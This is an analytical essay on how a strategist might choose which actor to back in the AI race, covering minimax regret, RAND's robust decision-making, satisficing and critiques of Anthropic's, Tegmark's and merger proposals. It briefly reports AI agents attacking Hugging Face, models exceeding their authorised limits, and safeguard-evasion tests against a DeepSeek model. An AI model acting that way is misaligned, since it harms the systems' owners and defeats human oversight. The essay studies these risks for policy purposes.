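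Dominitz and Manski think that intelligence matters most in a decision when specifying the possible states. They use "incredible certitude" for a confident belief with no credible basis, such as a list with a single state on it. A strategist who considers only a harsh rival makes this mistake. They might call someone a nihilist if she makes the list so long that it ignores credible information. This probably describes a strategist who includes a future in which the favoured actor's government commits genocide on every continent, simply because she can imagine it. Dominitz and Manski concede that calling for a "credible" list leaves open what "credible" means. Even a credible list will also omit possibilities that nobody has thought of.

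### The probabilities that come back

People adopt these rules to avoid probabilities they don't trust, but choosing which states to consider can have the same effect as assigning probabilities. When two options are left and the strategist must choose one outright, she applies minimax regret by comparing the most that each could lose against the other. In the example with the more effective backing, those losses occur in the harsh-rival and wrong-favourite states. She therefore makes the same choice as someone who uses expected value, thinks those two states equally likely and gives a mild rival no chance. On those odds, backing is worth 0.3978 and cutting risk 0.3854. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* reaches a similar result for a planner who knows only a range for a new policy's value. If she uses minimax regret, she acts as if her best estimate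 were the middle of the range.

A critic can conclude that the rule hides a judgement the strategist should make openly. She may think a mild rival is the likeliest of the three, in which case it is strange to act as though one were impossible. Her defender can answer that nobody claims those odds are true. They only describe her choice, and a different pair of options would produce different odds. On this view she has balanced two possible mistakes, which can be sensible even if no honest forecaster would accept the odds.

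The critic's point is still a useful check. When a rule recommends backing an AI leader, the strategist can work out which probabilities would have led to the same advice and ask whether she could defend them to a sceptical colleague. If she finds them absurd, she has beliefs about the probabilities, even if vague ones, and should use them, perhaps as limits of the kind that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule accepts.

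## Testing options over many possible futures

Maximin and minimax regret rank a fixed list of options. If nobody had thought of cutting risk, someone applying either rule would have chosen between doing nothing and backing the favoured actor, without learning that an option was missing. In robust decision-making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts also revise the list. They test each option over many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to design a better one.

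The method grew out of an argument about computer models. In the early 1980s RAND was simulating combat to advise on weapons and strategy. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, British ships needed weeks to reach the South Atlantic, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to use that time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics asked what the insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. RAND researchers later answered that a model too crude to forecast a war can still show which plans would go badly in which kinds of war.

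### The steps

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle. Decision-makers first list the uncertainties they can't control, their options, the relationships that connect options to results, and their measures of success. Analysts put the relationships into a model and run each option hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They then look for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which an option succeeds from those in which it fails. The decision-makers consider whether the benefits of a revised option would outweigh its drawbacks, and the cycle begins again.

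RAND, for example, tested a 25-year plan that a Southern California water agency wrote in 2005 without considering climate change. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, meaning it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least 3 per cent less of it reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

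RAND then tried a version that kept the same immediate steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set limit. This cut failures to about 30. The adaptive plan the agency finally chose had more recycling and storage, and it failed in 25 futures. The five-yearly comparison is a signpost, something planners agree in advance to watch so they know when to change course.

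RAND also studied whether the US government should go on backing insurance against terrorism. Of 17 uncertain factors, the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. On almost any other assumption, it would save them money. The agencies' doubtful assumption was about how their own government would act, which a strategist backing her own side in AI could also easily overlook.

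### How this differs from ranking a fixed list

In robust decision-making, the analyst starts with a policy and asks what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. Most quantitative advice instead starts with a forecast and recommends the best response to it, so people who disagree about the forecast argue about that and never get to the policy. Two officials who will never agree about Beijing's intentions might still agree on what would make a policy a mistake. Lempert and colleagues report that the water agency won support for its plan even from customers who doubted climate change.

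The list of options can also change during testing. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), gives the example of flood protection, where early runs might suggest a layout of walls that nobody had considered. In *Tough enough?* (2022), philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad quote RAND researchers as saying that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Maximin offers more, since it always gives an answer, but that answer can be no better than the options on its list.

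In a 2012 RAND review of two decades of national-security planning, Paul Davis asks analysts to do more than state their assumptions and present a best estimate. He imagines two strategies that both succeed in the expected case, but one also succeeds across a much wider range of conditions around it. Analysts who examined only the expected case would miss this difference.

### Nine futures for the illustrative example

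A small version of the method fits in one table. In the illustrative example, the favoured actor's conditional value is 0.8 and its chance of leading is 0.6, or 0.7 if the strategist backs it. Suppose the rival's conditional value could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe under backing could be 0.22, 0.25 or 0.28, which makes nine futures. In all of them, the chance of catastrophe is 0.20 if the strategist does nothing and 0.18 if the strategist cuts risk, so the values of those two options change only with the rival's conditional value.

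| Illustrative values | Rival scores 0.1 | Rival scores 0.3 | Rival scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4160 | 0.4800 | 0.5440 |
| Cut risk | 0.4264 | 0.4920 | 0.5576 |
| Back, with catastrophe at 0.22 | **0.4602** | **0.5070** | 0.5538 |
| Back, with catastrophe at 0.25 | **0.4425** | 0.4875 | 0.5325 |
| Back, with catastrophe at 0.28 | 0.4248 | 0.4680 | 0.5112 |

Backing beats cutting risk only in the three futures in bold. It beats doing nothing in six of the nine, so a strategist who didn't consider cutting risk might call it robust.

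The next step is to describe the futures in which backing fails. Put simply, backing loses to cutting risk whenever the rival scores 0.5 or the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.28. This description covers five of the six failures and none of the successes, but it misses the middle cell, where the rival scores 0.3, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25, and backing loses by only 0.0045. More exactly, backing beats cutting risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.277 if the rival scores 0.1, 0.243 if it scores 0.3 and 0.215 if it scores 0.5. Analysts with thousands of runs use statistical software to find such descriptions, and they also have to give up some accuracy for a description a minister can remember.

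Analysts can express these limits in terms of the probabilities people assign to different futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RAND study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a tax combined with technology subsidies over 1,611 futures, then mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities that someone might give to severe climate damage and to an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

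The AI example works in the same way. Suppose that the rival scores either 0.1 (harsh) or 0.5, that the chance of catastrophe under backing is either 0.22 or 0.28, and that the two are independent. If the harsh rival is 50 per cent likely, backing is better than cutting risk as long as the 0.28 figure is less than about 38 per cent likely. If the harsh rival is certain, that limit rises to about 95 per cent. If the harsh rival is less than about 10 per cent likely, backing is worse even if the chance of catastrophe is certain to be 0.22. A reader who finds one of these beliefs absurd can reject the advice that depends on it.

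Robalino and Lempert ended their climate study by searching the assumptions they had not varied for futures that would overturn their conclusion, and found none. The illustrative example fails that test. If the rival responds and backing raises the favoured actor's chance of leading to only 0.65, backing beats cutting risk in one future instead of three. The favoured actor's own value matters less. In the future where the rival scores 0.3 and backing wins, backing keeps winning until the favoured actor's value falls from 0.8 to about 0.52, and in the other two futures that value can fall further. A strategist who wants to improve this analysis should therefore look next at how much her help would raise the favoured actor's chance of leading.

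### Why counting futures can mislead

Backing is the better choice in three of the nine futures, but this does not mean it has a one-in-three chance of being right. That would follow only if the nine futures were equally likely, which nobody has argued. The count also depends on which futures the table includes, so it can change without any new evidence about AI. Adding a row in which backing raises the chance of catastrophe only to 0.21 would make backing better in six of twelve futures, whereas adding a row at 0.31 instead would make it better in three of twelve.

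Counting futures therefore has the same weakness as the Laplace rule. A larger model doesn't fix this, because someone still chooses the range of each input and how to sample it. The boundary between success and failure is more dependable because it doesn't depend on how many cells lie on either side.

### Uses in AI policy

RAND has mostly applied these methods in fields other than AI, and lists water, energy and coastal protection as typical uses. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a general case for them at a time when rapid growth in human activity makes some kind of social transformation inevitable. He argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when everyone, including the experts, is sure to be surprised. His argument applies well to AI, but it doesn't test any AI policy.

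Work on AI in 2026 has used the reasoning behind this method more than its computation. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public policy cannot depend on one forecast of technical progress to 2030, and recommends regular revision and controls that apply under stated conditions. It covers how governments should use and oversee AI, whoever builds it.

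Some people in AI governance want to go further and build open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, so that policy institutes could find where their plans fail. The scenarios would include events such as a blockade of Taiwan, the loss of its chip factories and changes of government in Washington. One risk is that if every institute adapted the same model, they would all miss the same surprises. Another is that AI companies could use an open model to predict what the institutes would do next.

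The closest thing to a test of strategies for the race is a comparison of three under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. The strategies are cooperative development, in which several developers share defensive technology; strategic advantage, in which one country or a small coalition tries to be first; and a global moratorium.

| | What favours it in the comparison |
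|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Easier alignment and longer timelines; with more than about 20 years to go, it comes first however hard alignment is |
| Strategic advantage | Fairly short timelines, with alignment neither easy nor nearly impossible |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment, unless there is plenty of time |

This resembles the method's search for conditions under which an option fails, and it shows why a strategist's views about alignment should affect whether she backs anyone. But the entries are the researchers' judgements, not the results of a model. The comparison also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts with no preference among them. It treats "strategic advantage" as a single strategy, usually with the United States and its allies in the lead, so it doesn't show how the advice would change with a different leader.

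As of 2026, no published study seems to apply robust decision-making to the choice between possible AI leaders. The main obstacle is probably that nobody has a tested model of how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would behave, as water agencies have for rainfall and pipes.

### Is "good enough" a reason to choose?

RAND's researchers have often recommended robust satisficing, which means picking the option that gives a good enough result over the widest range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice and say that trying to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty may be self-deceptive.

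The best argument for testing options over many futures is that, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the option that looks best on one set of probabilities could be terrible on others that the evidence also allows. The philosopher John Broome's advice to policymakers facing climate change, to settle on the best probabilities they can and then maximise expected value, carries this risk. In the illustrative table, a strategist whose best guess is a rival at 0.3 and a chance of catastrophe of 0.22 would back the favoured actor and expect to gain 0.015 over cutting risk. If the chance of catastrophe is really 0.28, she loses 0.024.

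People usually recommend robust satisficing because they think nobody has usable probabilities, but the method may depend on probabilities anyway. Saying that an option succeeds in "more" futures requires a way of measuring how many futures there are. In a founding paper of 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to the Laplace rule, with every acceptable result counting as 1 and every other result as 0.

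An advocate could instead count the probability distributions under which an option does well. Leonard Savage objected that this leads back to a single probability. If you give a 50 per cent chance to each of two views, one that a harsh rival is 20 per cent likely and the other that it is 60 per cent likely, you are committed to 40 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the evidence may not support any single distribution. The distributions in the set would then not be competing candidates for the truth, and a measure of how many favour an option would not be a probability. They aren't sure that this will persuade people, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a right answer to find. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. A strategist who counts the nine cells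 should therefore admit that she is weighting them equally.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an option should only have to be good enough. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, recommended it for people who search through options one at a time and need to know when to stop. The strategist already knows all her options, so his reason doesn't apply to her.

They find a better one in voting theory, where each future, or each probability distribution, is treated as a voter. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, each votes for its best option, as in an ordinary election. In the illustrative table, cutting risk then beats backing by six votes to three. But if the strategist divides cutting risk into three almost identical safety programmes, each slightly the best in two of those six futures, each programme gets two votes and backing wins with three. Approval voting,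 in which each voter supports every option it finds acceptable, avoids this because futures that approve of one safety programme will generally approve of the others too.

This works only if "acceptable" means passing a fixed standard. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret instead, counting an option as acceptable if it comes close to the best one available. Adding an option can then make a previously acceptable one unacceptable, the same problem that backing the rival caused for minimax regret in the last section. Lempert and his co-authors prefer regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will later look foolish beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

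A fixed standard still has to be set somewhere, and in the illustrative example the choice decides the advice.

| Lowest value that counts as good enough (illustrative) | Futures in which backing passes | Futures in which cutting risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | 8 | **9** |
| 0.45 | **7** | 6 |
| 0.47 | 5 | **6** |
| 0.50 | **4** | 3 |

The advice changes three times as the standard rises from 0.425 to 0.50, and no fact about AI determines which row the strategist should use. At 0.47, doing nothing passes in six futures, as many as cutting risk does, although cutting risk is better in every one of them. Mogensen and Thorstad propose treating passing as necessary but not sufficient, and removing dominated options separately. They also concede that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best method, and that several other methods need no standard of acceptability.

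Supporters of robust satisficing sometimes compare it to engineering. Builders make a bridge far stronger than their calculations require, which protects it from loads they didn't foresee. Likewise, an option that does tolerably in every future we can imagine may be more likely to do so in one we can't. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a similar argument without endorsing it. They add that there is little evidence that robust satisficing leads to better long-term decisions, because those decisions haven't yet had time to turn out well or badly. For decisions about AI leadership, such evidence would come too late to guide the choice.

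### When no probabilities seem usable

Some philosophers think our ignorance of the distant future is too deep for any method of handling uncertainty to fix. Hilary Greaves, who wrote the best-known treatment of this problem in 2016, calls it cluelessness. She accepts that unforeseeable effects can cancel out when we have no reason to expect them to favour one act over another. In harder cases, we have serious reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. The choice of an AI leader looks like one of these, because we have reason to think that backing the favoured actor might prevent centuries of tyranny and reason to think it might cause a race that ends in disaster.

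One way to represent such a person is with a set of unranked probability distributions. She then needs a rule for choosing with the whole set. The Maximal rule permits an option unless another option has a higher expected value on every distribution. If her set includes certainty about each of the nine illustrative futures, the rule forbids doing nothing, because cutting risk is always better. But it permits both backing and cutting risk, because each is better than the other in at least one future. Mogensen has argued elsewhere that a clueless person who follows this rule must also give up many of the usual rankings of charities.

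In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad complain that the Maximal rule lets any single distribution keep an option from being ruled out. Backing is permissible if it comes out ahead on one eccentric distribution, even if all the others count against it. Robust satisficing does take the others into account, but it does so by counting them, which raises the difficulties just described.

Broome would answer cluelessness with a best guess. This produces advice, but someone who is truly clueless will see the guess as arbitrary. A more promising reply is that the strategist is rarely clueless about everything. She may have no view on whether the rival would rule well for a thousand years, yet have evidence that another billion dollars of computing would hardly change who leads. Such evidence can narrow the set of probability distributions until backing is the worse choice under every one that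 remains, so that even the Maximal rule gives an answer.

This reply is weaker if the cluelessness extends to the effects of every option. Safety work, for example, might tempt developers to deploy sooner. A person who can't tell whether this harm outweighs the benefit can't rule out any option as dominated, so robust decision-making can only help her find out which effects she most needs to learn about.

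### Signposts, and a lead that nobody can undo

An adaptive plan for backing an AI leader would name the assumptions it depends on, a signpost for each, and a response. It might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The rival won't match the effort | Its leading researchers stop publishing, or state spending on computing jumps | Stop adding to the race and propose limits that both sides can check |
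| Backing adds little danger | Models exceed their authorised limits, or developers shorten their testing | Move money from backing to cutting risk |
| The favoured actor will stay restrained | Its government ignores a court, or a developer shuts out independent evaluators | Withdraw support |

Suppose, in the illustrative example, that the strategist starts by cutting risk and switches to backing only if the signposts point to one of the three futures in which backing is the better option. If late backing works as well as early backing, she does better in those three futures than if she had only cut risk, and no worse in the others. If late backing raises the favoured actor's chance of leading to only 0.65, switching is worthwhile in just one future. The value of waiting therefore depends on how early the signposts appear. Governments and companies keep their most important AI work secret,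 so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to respond.

Starting with backing is harder to reverse. Suppose that she backs the favoured actor, the rival responds, and the chance of catastrophe settles at 0.25. If she then withdraws, the favoured actor's chance of leading falls back to 0.6, but the danger remains. If the rival's leading is valued at 0.5, withdrawing is worth 0.51 and continuing is worth 0.5325, while doing nothing from the start would have been worth 0.544. Backing was a mistake, but withdrawing now would make things worse, so the signpost has arrived too late to help, however accurate it is. The order of the steps therefore matters. A government that begins with cooperation can usually change to racing later, but one that begins by racing may have lost the trust it needs to propose a treaty.

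Once an actor has a decisive strategic advantage, the planned response may be impossible, so a strategist who discovers that the leader she backed is a tyrant may be unable to correct her choice. The water agency, by contrast, could correct its plan every five years because the aquifer was still there and nobody had a reason to stop the correction.

She can choose warning signs beforehand and tie a response to them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once systems cross agreed thresholds of danger. This would fix the warning signs and the response before anyone knows who will be ahead when systems cross the thresholds. She can also prefer help that leaves other people able to object, such as support that depends on access for outside evaluators.

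Someone still has to carry out the response. In the climate study, Robalino and Lempert assumed that later legislatures would follow the rules for adjusting the tax, and did not examine how to make them do so. With AI, the duty to hold back would often fall on the leader, just when it had the most to gain from ignoring the signpost. A plan that relies on the leader's consent fails if the leader refuses, so the most important triggers are those that other actors can still enforce.

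## Testing three real recommendations

Strategists who want to influence who leads in AI usually recommend one of three things: that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China, that people support the company that seems most careful, or that Western governments merge the competing efforts into a single project. In each case, they assume they know who ought to lead. RAND's Rideout strategy mostly avoids that assumption, so it is a good standard of comparison.

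### Preparing for a future under any leader

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States because the racers expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their alternative draws on what steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The usual example is submarine missiles, which could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had much to gain from attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these appear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, similarly proposes replacing threats to attack a rival's AI projects with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

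Brian Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience could even decide who wins. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, as the sociologist Charles Perrow expected of complex technologies in general. A country that gets advanced AI first will benefit gradually and suffer accidents along the way. In an invented example, the leader gains 10 a year and loses 4 to accidents, while a country that starts two years later also gains 10 but loses only 2. The latecomer catches up eight years after the leader started. Jackson's argument covers futures between radical abundance and extinction. It won't reassure anyone who fears that the leader will dominate the world within months.

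In the formula, resilience leaves the chances of leading alone and makes life under the wrong leader less bad. In the illustrative example with the rival at 0.1, backing the favoured actor is worth 0.4425. If the strategist spends on resilience instead, and the favoured actor's chance of leading stays at 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe at 0.20, she does as well once the rival's conditional value rises to about 0.18:

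$$0.80 \times (0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.183) \approx 0.4425$$

To do that, resilience would have to make comfortable but closed futures out of about a fifth of those in which the rival abuses its power. If the rival scores 0.5, doing nothing already beats backing, so resilience does too.

The case for resilience is weakest if a leader gains a decisive advantage quickly. Suppose resilience would raise the harsh rival's score from 0.1 to 0.4 if a leader's advantage builds slowly, but would achieve nothing if the advantage becomes decisive within weeks. Resilience is then at least as good as backing if the slow case is more than about 28 per cent likely. Someone who thinks a sudden decisive advantage is more likely can therefore still prefer resilience, unless she is nearly sure of it.

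### Keep the United States and its allies ahead

Amodei set out the best-known version of this advice in a 2024 essay, which *The Hopium Wars* quotes at length. In his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up quickly and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. It uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Eventually even its worst adversaries do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

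His company, Anthropic, made the plan more specific in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible worlds. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China cannot match a 2028 model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

Anthropic thinks chips will decide between them. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting data centres in Southeast Asia and training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. It therefore asks the US government to close the gaps in its export controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

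To test this advice, a strategist needs to know how far the measures would widen the lead, whether the lead would last until AI becomes decisive, how much worse a Chinese lead would be, and how the measures would change the chance of catastrophe. In the illustrative example, the advice is most sensitive to the change in the chance of catastrophe. With the rival at 0.5, reducing the danger that backing adds by 1.6 points strengthens the case for the advice as much as raising the favoured actor's chance of leading by five points.

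Anthropic believes that a wide lead would make the world safer because a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and the US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse of released models. They are weak evidence about whether a Chinese lab would lose control of a much more powerful system, and no evidence about whether pushing China further behind would make it more careful.

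Tegmark believes the reverse, and calls the contest a suicide race. He argues that an ordinary arms race leaves its winner ahead, but that both sides lose this one if either finishes. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.9 if the strategist does nothing. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the most extra danger he could accept to get a better leader is about 1.2 points if the rival scores 0.1, and 0.4 if it scores 0.5. On these figures, he should reject almost any policy that speeds up the race.

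A commenter on Tegmark's essay thinks the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarian rule. He guesses that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5 to 25 per cent, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. The second number strongly affects how much extra catastrophe risk a policy can justify. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and we score a lasting authoritarian future at 0.1 and any other surviving future at 0.8, then cutting the chance of lasting authoritarianism by a sixth, from 60 to 50 per cent, justifies up to 13 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. If the chance of authoritarianism starts at 10 per cent, the same proportional cut justifies only 1.3 points. Two people who agree about the danger of losing control can therefore differ tenfold in how much extra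 risk they would accept.

Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as national safety standards allow. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe, much as drug makers must before selling a drug. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as both did for medicines and aircraft. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because an unsafe drug gives a country no strategic advantage. A government that thinks AGI will bring dominance has a strong reason to exempt its own project.

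Under Anthropic's plan, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be just about long enough for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei wants, but a leader that used all of it would finish level with China, in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid. Today's lead of several months would allow much less. Chip controls do help, since a leader willing to wait can wait longer if its rival is slower, but they add no time for safety work if the leader carries on at full speed.

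In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly, whereas Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so matching American models would not guarantee that China used them better. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, which the controls may have encouraged.

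One of Ding's readers objected that he barely considers AI that rapidly improves itself. Ding does give the example of a three-engineer OpenAI team that built software without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes, but a team that small can't settle the question either way. His history is probably a better guide to how quickly armies reorganise than to how quickly AI research speeds up, and Anthropic's case depends on both.

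He also doubts that a large American lead is safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races, in which adding teams makes matters worse when capability is low but better when it is higher. That result is about the number of teams, so it supports his doubt only loosely. He argues more directly that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation on safety, especially if governments later want to use the chips to verify an agreement.

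Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist, raises a similar problem in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, noting that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. This resembles the case in the model by Roussel and colleagues where the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. Sinha says that case ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it loses its supply of chips. Yet he counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The Chinese response has been hostile. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance.

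Someone who fears the race can't accept the whole entente strategy, because it includes rapid scaling. She could accept chip controls if American developers were required to spend the extra time on safety, and if she thought China would race about as hard without the controls. This position is narrower than Anthropic's or Tegmark's, and it still requires an estimate of how China will react.

The choice between this advice and the Rideout strategy depends largely on whether Anthropic or Ding is right about how quickly a government can turn a new model into military power. If it takes weeks, being first matters a great deal because the defender has little time to develop counters. A 12-month lead is worth less if it takes years, because defences have time to improve.

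### Support the company that seems most careful

Amodei founded Anthropic on the idea that somebody will build powerful AI, so careful people should be among the builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls this a middle way between refusing to build, which would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and building recklessly fast. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk of people losing control of a model is not fixed but depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

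The strategist has to estimate how much safer this company is than whoever would otherwise lead, whether it would stay careful under pressure, how far her support would help it to lead, and how its presence affects other developers. If she is comparing two American companies, she may have no reason to think that one would govern the world better than the other. The conditional values then cancel, and backing pays only if

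$$(p' - p)\,\delta > r' - r$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which the careful company's lead reduces the chance of catastrophe, and $r$ and $r'$ are the chances of catastrophe if the other company leads. In the illustrative example, backing raises the favoured actor's chance of leading by 0.10. If the careful company would halve the 0.20 chance of catastrophe, $\delta$ is also 0.10, and backing pays only if it adds less than one percentage point of danger. In the example it adds five. Even a company certain to avoid catastrophe would justify only two.

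The advice therefore depends most on how the company affects other developers. For the advice to hold, the company's example has to make them safer by nearly as much as its competition makes them more reckless. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that companies copy good practices, though he is the only witness and has an interest in the conclusion. On the other side, Anthropic's own paper says that Chinese labs distil American models and use them to speed up their research. If so, a careful company that releases a better model also helps developers it considers careless.

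In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can raise standards from second place. If so, a strategist who wants Anthropic's influence on standards has little reason to help it get ahead.

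The company's caution may also be weakest when it matters most. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a good argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may drop out and leave the field to the others. But the argument for backing the company assumed that it would behave differently from its competitors, and it now promises less of a difference in a close race. Suppose the ten-point reduction in danger applies only when the company is well ahead, which is the case in half the scenarios where it leads. The average reduction is then five points, and the most extra danger that backing can justify falls to half a point.

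In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He explained that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

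- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the same access as employees and check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with China. Sinha lists four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

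The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call within days. But as Sinha remarks, none of them named a rate of progress, so endorsing it required nothing of them.

Some critics object to who is making the recommendation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should help police it. Sinha questions the independence of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite the evaluators in and keep a narrow power to redact what they publish. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

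Sinha also cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule requiring a certificate for every model with a given capability could preserve the companies' ranking from when the rule took effect. As a reason for doubt, he notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and that a company doesn't usually capture a government that is punishing it.

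People who disagree about Anthropic's character could still agree on rules for every developer, such as a duty to report incidents and a requirement to be tested by evaluators whom a public body appoints and pays. These rules would be useful whether or not Anthropic deserves its reputation. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants companies to adopt standards voluntarily in the meantime because he thinks laws take too long. But a voluntary standard works only as long as the leader is willing to follow it, and the strategist can't rely on that if she has misjudged the company.

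The Rideout strategy is safer against a misjudgement of this kind because it doesn't require her to rank companies, but it may still need help from a company at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In one month Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs than in the whole of 2025. Ding draws a further lesson from the case, since the work also showed that many of the partners' systems were already fairly well defended. A less careful developer might have sold the model to everyone at once. So a careful company near the front can give defenders a head start even without a long lead, as long as it has a model that attackers don't yet have.

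### Merge the efforts into one project

Advocates of a single project want Western governments to pool the chips, researchers and money now divided among several companies. They expect this to end the race between American companies, make theft harder and put a technology of great military importance under public control. One version is an American Manhattan Project, another would include allied governments, and a third would include China.

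Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They find most of the effects hard to predict. One project would end racing within the West but might frighten China into racing harder. It would be easier to protect than several companies, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it. They worry most about who would control it, because a merged project would probably have close ties to the US government and far more power than any other organisation, with no competing Western project to check it. Mainly for that reason, they tentatively conclude that merging would be a bad idea, though they stress how uncertain they are.

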